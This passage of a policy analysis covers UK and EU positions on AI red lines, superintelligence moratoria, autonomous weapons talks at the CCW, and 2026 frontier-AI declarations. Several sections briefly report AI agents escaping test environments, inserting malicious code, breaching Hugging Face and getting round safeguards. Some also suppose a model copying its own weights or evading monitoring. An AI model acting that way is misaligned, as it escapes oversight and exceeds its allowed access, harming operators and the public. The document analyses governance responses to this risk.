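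The programme did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, would let businesses test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. The government also made some targeted changes, as Kendall had suggested it would. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, gave ministers powers to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots they had not covered. Neither measure limits the capabilities a frontier model may have.

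A week after the King's Speech, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson asked in the Commons where the AI bill was. Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which mainly covers investment, skills and adoption.

### Ministers' answers on red lines and superintelligence

With no bill to debate, members of the House of Lords asked about limits on frontier AI in two short debates and two question sessions in January and February 2026. Much of the discussion was about superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human intelligence across all domains. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, had helped several speakers prepare.

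In the first debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking as a signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that renaming AISI had muddled safety with security. Leong promised nothing that Fairfax had asked for. He talked about AISI's tests, investment and "responsible global norms", and said that safety meant keeping human control over progress, not stopping it.

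Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked directly about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), he pointed out that countries had agreed arms control treaties during the Cold War. He also cited the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. At the time nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than about two days, so Britain had set a limit before the technology reached it. The rule lasted for 40 years.

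Several peers who shared his fears thought a moratorium would fail:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would not take part and might obstruct it.
- Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, thought it would be unenforceable.
- Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservative opposition, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on in secret while Western developers stopped.

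Markham's objection is strongest against a moratorium by Western countries alone, which Hunt had not proposed. It also depends on superintelligence being easy to build in secret. Lord Goldsmith had argued the opposite in the earlier debate, noting that the most advanced systems need large data centres and chips made with scarce, specialised machines. That probably gives governments a way to monitor frontier developers today. It may not last, because the cost of building a model of a given ability has tended to fall quickly, according to AISI. US opposition was the harder problem, and nobody in the debate had a solution.

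Clement-Jones raised the Global Call again, this time inaccurately describing it as a demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The Call's organisers do not endorse any particular red line. His description fits a separate statement with 800 prominent signatories, which Baroness Foster mentioned in the same debate.

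Lloyd, replying for the government, did not mention the Call or say whether ministers would ever support a moratorium. She said AI had to remain "secure and controllable" and listed the UK's work with AISI, the UN and the Council of Europe. She mainly argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her reply as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal.

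In these debates the government neither endorsed nor rejected the Global Call. Its answers on related questions suggest it was not keen. In June Lloyd sidestepped Clement-Jones's question about championing binding international obligations. Kendall was blunter about a pause, saying it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage".

PauseAI replied that no serious campaigner wanted the UK to stop alone. Kendall's argument does not apply to an international pause, which would bind other nations too. She could have argued that they would never agree to one or would cheat, but those are different arguments, and they leave open whether the UK should seek one.

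Some supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI adopted the government's language of security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would forbid the development of AI that can seriously damage British security because it can circumvent or displace human authorities. Breaching this capability limit could lead to a prison sentence, and the government would also have to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Browne (2026) similarly argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

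### The Foreign Secretary's warning

Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was much more direct about the need for international rules than her colleagues in the technology department had been. On 6 July 2026 the magazine of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, published her essay *Britain's place in the new world order*. Cooper (2026) counted AI among the forces behind a gathering "storm", along with economic coercion, climate change and geopolitical instability.

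Cooper warned that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and wanted governments to agree on international guardrails, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*. She argued that countries had agreed to control nuclear weapons only after seeing what they could do, and that the world must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima". Bernama's *Uk's Cooper* reported that she considered an agreement on AI security necessary to exploit the technology's potential safely.

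Cooper was therefore asking other states to negotiate before a disaster, but it is less clear what she wanted them to agree to. Turner, previewing the essay in *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*, expected her to say that companies' voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that guardrails should be binding. Turner also expected her to call for stricter testing before release and for allies to share information about AI threats as they do about military ones. If she did mean binding rules, she was going well beyond Lloyd, who had avoided committing to them in the Lords two weeks earlier. Even on Turner's account, she would have been asking for tests and transparency, with no list of forbidden capabilities.

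The nuclear comparison supports her point about timing but is less help in deciding what to do. States did not open the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and that treaty let five countries keep their weapons. In January, Markham had drawn a gloomier lesson from the same history, saying that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they are hard to build and fairly easy to detect.

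Cooper soon left her post as foreign secretary. Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expected him to have difficulty balancing domestic priorities against an increasingly tense international situation. Narayan stayed on as AI minister and began attending Cabinet. On 4 September he received a letter, published as UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking for the government's view of the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This was a fair test of the new approach, because the government now officially treated loss of control as a security matter and the breach was close to a case of it.

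### What the word "security" changed

Critics can make a good case that the UK's aims became narrower after February 2025. AISI stopped looking at discrimination and took on police and defence work. Ministers let the AI bill drop and often answered peers' questions about catastrophic risks with plans for investment. They also broadened "security" to include economic strength. In a speech to RUSI in 2026, Kendall called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment and sovereignty in AI. The government gave about £500 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies, compared with up to £15 million for its grant programme for research on keeping AI under control, on top of AISI's own budget.

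But the renaming is a poor explanation for most of this. The Conservative government had also refused to legislate, even while it often talked about safety. Labour's ministers mostly justified the delay by saying that AI has many uses and that existing regulators should deal with them, an argument unrelated to security. Discrimination had always been a small part of AISI's plans.

The opposite reading is that the new name protected AISI. By 2025 "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington, and the US government dropped it from the name of its own institute that June. AISI kept testing frontier models, including for self-replication and deception, and the companies kept cooperating. The security services began to treat loss of control as a problem, which made it harder to dismiss as science fiction. Peers repeatedly quoted McCallum's warning when they asked for international limits.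 No one can know whether AISI would have lost its funding or access under the old name, but this reading fits its testing record better than the first.

It fits the record on red lines less well. Treating a danger as a security threat can be a reason to prohibit something, as Sobel and Browne argued, but ministers used it mainly as a reason to monitor the danger and build up British industry. The security framing may also have made AISI's access to frontier models more fragile. If a model is a security matter, the government of the country where it was built has an obvious reason to examine it first and decide which foreigners may see it, as the White House tried to do in September 2026.

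## EU and UK positions on autonomous weapons, 2018–2026

Governments have debated red lines for autonomous weapons since 2014, nine years before the Bletchley summit. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, the UK and all the EU member states. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

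In 2023 the parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidance.

### The two-tier proposal

Most of the talks have centred on a two-tier approach that France and Germany promoted from 2021 and set out in a joint paper with five other European countries in 2022. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

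*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), shows what this could look like. Its first tier would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would also refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

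The second tier would require armies to limit the types of target, the area and length of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They would also need a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

The first tier partly repeats the laws of war, which already forbid indiscriminate weapons. A government could accept it without giving up any weapon it could lawfully use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, wants a broader first tier. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for the same ban and for another on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict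 or control. Two governments can therefore both support "two tiers" and disagree about whether an army may use autonomous weapons to target soldiers.

### Testing human control on a loitering munition

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one over a 10 km by 10 km area, with a two-hour time limit and instructions to attack only air-defence radars. The drone detects a signal, matches it to a stored list of enemy radars, and strikes without anyone approving the attack.

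The commander knows what kind of object the drone will hit, but not which one, when, or who will be nearby. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* identifies this uncertainty as a general feature of autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Most versions require the user to understand how the weapon behaves, to know enough about the area to judge whether an attack there would be lawful, and to be able to limit or stop it. A user of the radar-hunting drone would probably meet these requirements over an empty desert but might not over a town, because an enemy could drive a mobile radar into a hospital car park an hour after launch. A shorter flight or a working radio link would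 help.

The UK's test for autonomous weapons is "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, a person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. A drone without a radio link could therefore meet this test, even over a town, if the commander had good reason to think the limits were tight enough. British forces would still have to obey the laws of war, which require precautions to spare civilians.

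The UK Ministry of Defence's best argument for flexibility is missile defence. A warship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a sailor can react, so requiring a person to approve every shot could leave it defenceless. But a standard that depends entirely on context is hard to enforce. If a drone destroyed a hospital, an outsider would struggle to show that the UK had broken its own policy, because the policy sets no maximum operating area or flight time. Meaningful human control is also somewhat vague, though its supporters want to write minimum limits into law.

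The GGE's draft used a phrase between the two, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025. The draft would require limits on the drone's area, time and targets, which the commander has set. It would also accept a self-destruct mechanism instead of a radio link.

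The ICRC would set a stricter limit on the drone's targets, allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. This would rule out a bridge that troops are using. If the commander changed the target from radars to people carrying rifles, the ICRC's ban would forbid the drone altogether.

### The European Parliament and the EU's common line

On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to call for a treaty banning weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. It asked the EU's foreign policy chief and the member states to agree on a common position before that November's CCW meeting and to work towards treaty negotiations. In January 2021 the Parliament repeated that governments must ban systems entirely outside human control, in a broad resolution on AI that passed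 by 364 votes to 274.

These resolutions did not bind the EU, but the Parliament also helps write the EU's spending laws. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against humans. It exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

This is the closest EU law comes to a red line on autonomous weapons, but it restricts only what the fund can finance. A member state can still develop an excluded project with its own money. It is also debatable whether "strikes against humans" covers the radar-hunting drone, whose target is a machine with a crew.

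In its common statements at the CCW, which require unanimity, the EU has maintained that humans must make decisions about lethal force, keep control of the weapons they use and remain accountable. It has also expressed support for the two-tier approach. In a working paper that eight other European countries also signed, the European Union (2025) described the CCW as an "essential and integral part" of the laws of war. These positions are compatible with a treaty, but they do not commit all 27 governments to negotiating one.

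### Austria, France, Germany and Poland

In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Moyes (2025) lists them in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Fourteen were EU members, including Austria, France and Germany. The list did not include Poland, Romania, the Baltic states or the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks.

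Austria has pushed hardest for common rules on autonomous weapons. It joined Brazil and Chile in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018, has led the UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject since 2023, and hosted an international conference in Vienna in 2024. Its diplomats argue that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and weaken it.

France and Germany helped design the two-tier approach but have been more willing to accept a slower process. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France said that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations and that it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Germany looked forward to "a meaningful instrument" without insisting on negotiations. Austria told the meeting that another round of discussion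 would solve nothing, and Ireland agreed.

Poland has been closer to the UK and the United States. It joined their 2023 proposal, which restated existing law, and later abstained on two General Assembly resolutions. One likely reason is that it borders Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states also withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and ThePrint links their withdrawals to Russian threats. But fear of Russia can't be the whole explanation, because Finland left the landmine treaty and still joined the 42 states ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

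### Why the AI Act leaves out military AI

The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy has its own rules. It also describes international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

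The first reason is a real legal obstacle, since the EU's internal-market powers are a weak basis for regulating how national armed forces use weapons. The second would be more persuasive if international law had specific rules on autonomous weapons. Only the general laws of war currently apply to them, so the exclusion leaves the issue to a forum where Russia can block an agreement.

Nor does the Framework Convention on AI fill the gap, since it excludes national defence too.

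The exclusion depends on the software's purpose. The Act would not apply to the drone's recognition software if a company sold it only to armies, but if the company also sold it to police for spotting vehicles, that product would have to follow the Act's civilian rules.

### The UK's case against a new treaty

British governments of both main parties have maintained that the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons. Those laws apply to every weapon, whatever its technology, and hold commanders responsible for how they use it. On this view, a new treaty could outlaw useful defensive systems, and countries that ignore the current rules could ignore the new ones too.

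The UK has been willing to describe prohibitions, though. In 2023 it proposed draft articles with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Poland later became a sponsor too. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or designed to attack civilians. They would also have states limit a weapon's targets, area and operating time. Their structure is close to that of the European two-tier plan. The main difference is that the sponsors presented the articles as a description of what existing law requires, so they saw no need for a treaty.

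A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023. Its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee wanted ministers to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, lead efforts towards an effective international instrument, and seek a ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

The UK government replied in February 2024 and refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It said that campaigners tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this threatened British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The refusal makes sense as a negotiating tactic, but it left Parliament without a clear description of what UK policy covered.

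The UK government restated its commitment to human political control of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In 2022, the UK, France and the United States had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is the UK's clearest red line on military AI and matches the first example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, though it is a political promise and not a treaty obligation.

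The Labour government changed the UK's tone more than its policy. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned the UN in September 2024 that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and promised that the UK would lead again. A year later, the UK did not join the 42-state declaration, which Moyes criticises because the UK had repeatedly called the CCW the right place for the issue. He also accuses the UK of helping to lead a statement in New York in May 2025 that was meant to stop discussion from moving outside Geneva.

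In November 2025 an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The minister, Stephen Doughty, called the CCW and its expert group "the appropriate forum" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). The same month, the United Kingdom (2025) described the group's discussions as "constructive and detailed" in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting.

By October 2026 the UK's wider policy on military AI consisted mainly of voluntary cooperation. Asked how the UK was working with partners to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran said it promoted "safe, legal and ethical" use. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records her examples, none of which prohibits anything: a UN resolution the UK had co-sponsored, work with NATO, and a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. Ministry of Defence rules from 2024 govern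 how the armed forces manage the risks of AI, while the 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027.

### The votes at the UN

The General Assembly can't make binding rules on weapons, but its votes show where governments stand when no single country can block the result. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the three years from 2023 to 2025:

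| Resolution | For–against–abstained | UK | Austria | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023: asks the Secretary-General for a report | 152–4–11 | For | For | For | For | For |
| December 2024: sets up consultations in New York | 166–3–15 | For | For | For | For | Abstained |
| December 2025: urges the CCW to finish its elements | 164–6–7 | For | For | For | For | Abstained |

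The UK's voting record looks identical to Austria's, which shows how little these resolutions required of states. The 2025 text came closest to a commitment, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and 156 states backed it at the committee stage (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A week later, Doughty avoided saying whether the UK supported negotiations. Ministers could defend both the vote and his answer because the phrase "future negotiation" set no date.

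The 2025 vote did separate the UK from the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions but opposed the third.

### The expert group's final report

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon, a category that includes the radar-hunting drone, as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it.

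The definition may cover much more than drones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts counted only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final wording requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor might find the target, a computer confirm it and a distant launcher fire. Each could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it is capable of contributing, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a new weapon's. The UK's planned targeting web could raise the question of whether its components need such reviews.

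Other parts of the report became weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Norway regretted losing another safeguard, a requirement that a human authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The December draft would have required human intervention if, for example, the drone found no radars and its software widened the search to the trucks that usually accompany them. The final report does not require this, although the attack would still have to comply with the laws of war.

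European governments judged the result differently. The UK delegate told the September meeting that the UK "warmly welcomes" the report. Austria found it "quite below our expectations" and objected that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain maintained that the report kept the two tiers. Brazil complained that the prohibitions were diluted, and the ICRC regretted that the text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons. Both accounts can be right, because the report still separates forbidden weapons from permitted ones but gives less detail about which weapons are forbidden.

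### The Review Conference of November 2026

By then, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. Seventy of them were among the 128 CCW parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Edwards reports that campaigners counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations. France and Germany, which had written a paper with Belgium and Singapore on the options, did not join the proposal. On the first day, Russia delayed proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States then suggested five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

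The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted the decision and again called for a treaty.

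The outcome was much closer to what the UK had asked for in September than to what Austria wanted. The new mandate built on the report, had broad support and stayed within the CCW, as British diplomats had sought. The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a guarantee that the rules would be voluntary, so supporters of a treaty can try again in 2028.

They could also negotiate outside the CCW. Governments agreed treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, without the United States, Russia or China. Singapore objected in September that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective if the states most able to build them stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against splitting the talks between forums. These objections are serious, but the UK, France and Germany joined both treaties even though the largest military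 powers did not.

### Why governments accept a ban in one field and not the other

France and Germany support prohibitions on some autonomous weapons, yet in 2023 they resisted even binding duties for general-purpose models. One explanation is that the weapons ban would restrict them little. Its first tier covers weapons that a law-abiding army could not use anyway, much as the AI Act's bans cover practices that few large European companies sell. Their support weakens when a ban would take away something useful. A prohibition on targeting people could do that, and it never entered the agreed text.

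Weapons negotiators can also build on existing law, which requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians, even when software chooses the target. No equivalent law describes an unacceptable frontier model. The CCW's parties set a precedent for acting early when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Governments buy and control their own weapons, whereas private companies build frontier models.

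Compliance is hard to verify in both fields. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. If governments refused every limit they could not easily verify, they would have to reject the weapons ban too.

The UK has tended to take the opposite position. It resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons but in late 2026 sought international agreement that humans must keep control of frontier AI. Self-interest probably explains much of this. An autonomous weapon that works as planned gives its owner an advantage, and British ministers did not want to surrender that advantage to Russia. A frontier model that escapes human control endangers everyone, including the country that built it. In addition, most of the companies that would have to accept limits on frontier models are foreign.

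No army wants a weapon it cannot control either, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Governments disagree mainly about how strict that control must be. Russia, one of the firmest opponents of new rules, told the September 2026 meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, and that each state should decide what form it takes.

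## The EU and the calls for control of frontier AI, September–December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging rival AI companies to "pace the frontier", by which he meant increasing the capabilities of their best models more slowly. Four days later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used the same phrase in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. Over the next eleven weeks, von der Leyen and several EU governments signed international statements on frontier AI, and some ministers asked for a global pact. The statements deal with testing, incident reports and meetings between states. Neither of the two main texts lists anything that a model must never be able to do.

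### Von der Leyen's speech of 16 September

In her State of the Union speech, von der Leyen warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from models that improve themselves (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

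She based her case for slowing down on the companies' own statements, telling MEPs that their chief executives were saying it was time to slow down on "self-recursive" models, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

This is decent evidence, because the developers know their models best and a slowdown would cost them money. But the industry was divided. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. A company that is ahead may also like a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. If the EU's position depends on chief executives' views, it could weaken as soon as those views change.

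The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying in a speech that she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how to support the industry's efforts at pacing. She also wanted to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber, and she greeted him at the start of the speech.

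The second promise was less new than it sounded, since the EU and the UK already belonged to the same network of AI testing institutes, which the UK co-ordinates. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official list of quotes and initiatives from the speech, says the EU will "continue working" with its partners. The other AI initiative on the list is a set of industry projects for November in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space.

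Von der Leyen also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. A year earlier, the Commission had described European AI as essential to Europe's independence. The change matters for red lines because a government that does not expect to build the most capable models gives up less by limiting them.

### What pacing would and would not limit

Pacing limits how fast AI develops but does not prohibit any capability. If the leading developers agreed to train a new model only once a year, testers and legislators would benefit from more time to prepare, but developers would still eventually produce a model that could copy itself to outside servers.

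Besides a slower pace, Amodei had asked for outside evaluators based inside the labs and an exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that much of this had been law in Europe since August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The objection is fair on evaluating risks but weaker on pacing, since the Act does not limit how quickly a developer may improve its models.

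The Commission could still "support" pacing in a practical way, without a new law, by issuing guidance on which safety agreements between developers it would tolerate. EU law has its own prohibition on agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the Commission enforces it. Two developers that agreed to delay their next models could therefore risk breaking EU law even with an American waiver.

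Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen's invitation gave no date for the meeting and did not name any of the companies.

### A mixed response

MEPs were divided. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This is a strong objection to European controls on what companies build, but a weaker one to controls on what they sell, because the AI Act applies to foreign models on the EU market.

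Soares and Jahangir interviewed other critics, who doubted the Commission's motives or its capacity. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, thought the invitation to the labs showed that the EU was seeking a role in governing frontier risks, but warned that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own, including the ability to evaluate AI systems.

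Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after working with industry to deregulate. Her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) offers some support for this charge, since it credits the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals with cutting administrative costs by around €17 billion a year. But the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the duties for the most capable models, so Vranken's complaint applies better to hiring software than to frontier AI.

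Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the directness of the speech but said it lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. The international statement that von der Leyen signed five days later dealt with independent evaluation but barely covered the other two points.

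### The Call for Control, clause by clause

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* came out on 21 September on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, among other places. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
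2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

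Suppose a company's testers find that a new model copies its weights to an outside server without being told to.

The company has already run the test that the Call's signatories request, and if outsiders checked the result, it has also met the request for independent evaluation. The signatories do not ask it to withhold the model. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a legislature can make a test compulsory. The EU has largely done so in Article 55 of the AI Act. Requiring independent evaluation would go further than the Act, whose preamble accepts internal as well as external testing.

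The Call does not define "serious safety incident", so it is unclear whether the company must report the copying. The AI Act's definition requires actual harm, so copying that harmed nobody might not qualify. If other governments adopted the same definition, they would not hear about the near misses that would give them the earliest warning.

The institution is the Call's most ambitious request. If its members had agreed on self-copying as a capability threshold, the institution would call a meeting once someone reported that a model had crossed that threshold. Under the Call, it could not order the company to wait, so the company could release the model before the meeting took place.

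This still goes further than the Seoul summit, where ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk but attached no consequence to crossing them. A meeting is a small consequence, but governments that host no frontier developer would learn of the danger and could press the governments that do. The institution would need a way to find out that a threshold had been crossed, which is presumably why the signatories mention verification. They asked UN members only to "explore" the idea, so a government can honour the request by discussing the idea and rejecting it.

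One sentence outside the three requests comes closer to a red line: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." It has no exceptions and does not mention benefits, but it states a principle without defining control or setting a rule for models that fail to meet it. If a model evaded monitoring in one test out of a hundred, its developer could argue that it was under control, and a critic could argue that it was not.

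### Who signed the Call

The Finnish version lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. Eight are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. A day later, reporting on the Dutch government's publication of the text, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in all and named the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees.

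The Commission's president signed the statement, but the British prime minister, who was planning his own agreement, did not. The statement stayed open to other leaders, though neither France nor the UK is known to have joined since.

The eight EU signatories have about 38% of the EU's population, while a qualified majority requires 15 states with 65%. If France joined them, the share would rise to roughly 53%, but a law or treaty mandate based on the Call would still need at least six more governments. Leaders who endorse testing and an institution to be "explored" also have not promised to vote for a capability limit.

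Germany signed even though it had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023. By September 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz was asking for compulsory testing.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

France and the UK both signed the next text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron's office, the Élysée, published it, and the Dutch government calls it a declaration. It cites earlier efforts as its groundwork, including the Seoul commitments, the UN Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI and the Call for Control. Unlike the Call for Control, it has companies among its signatories.

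| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Signed | Not a signatory |
| EU member states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Finland, France, Netherlands |
| UK | Had not signed by 22 September | Signed |
| Other countries | Include Norway, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa | Bahrain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Sierra Leone |
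| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Strongest wording on limits | AI "must remain" under human control | Developers must be able to shut down models within their control |

Google, Meta and xAI, which all signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, are not on the Paris list. Neither are the US and China.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should concentrate on dangerous misuse, such as cyber-attacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in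 a standard format and to build a public repository, which could include testing tools and stress test results.

A standard format would help with one of the difficulties that any capability limit faces. If one institute reports how many stages of self-replication a model completes and another reports an overall risk score, nobody can say whether two models are equally dangerous. Governments would need comparable numbers before they could agree on a maximum.

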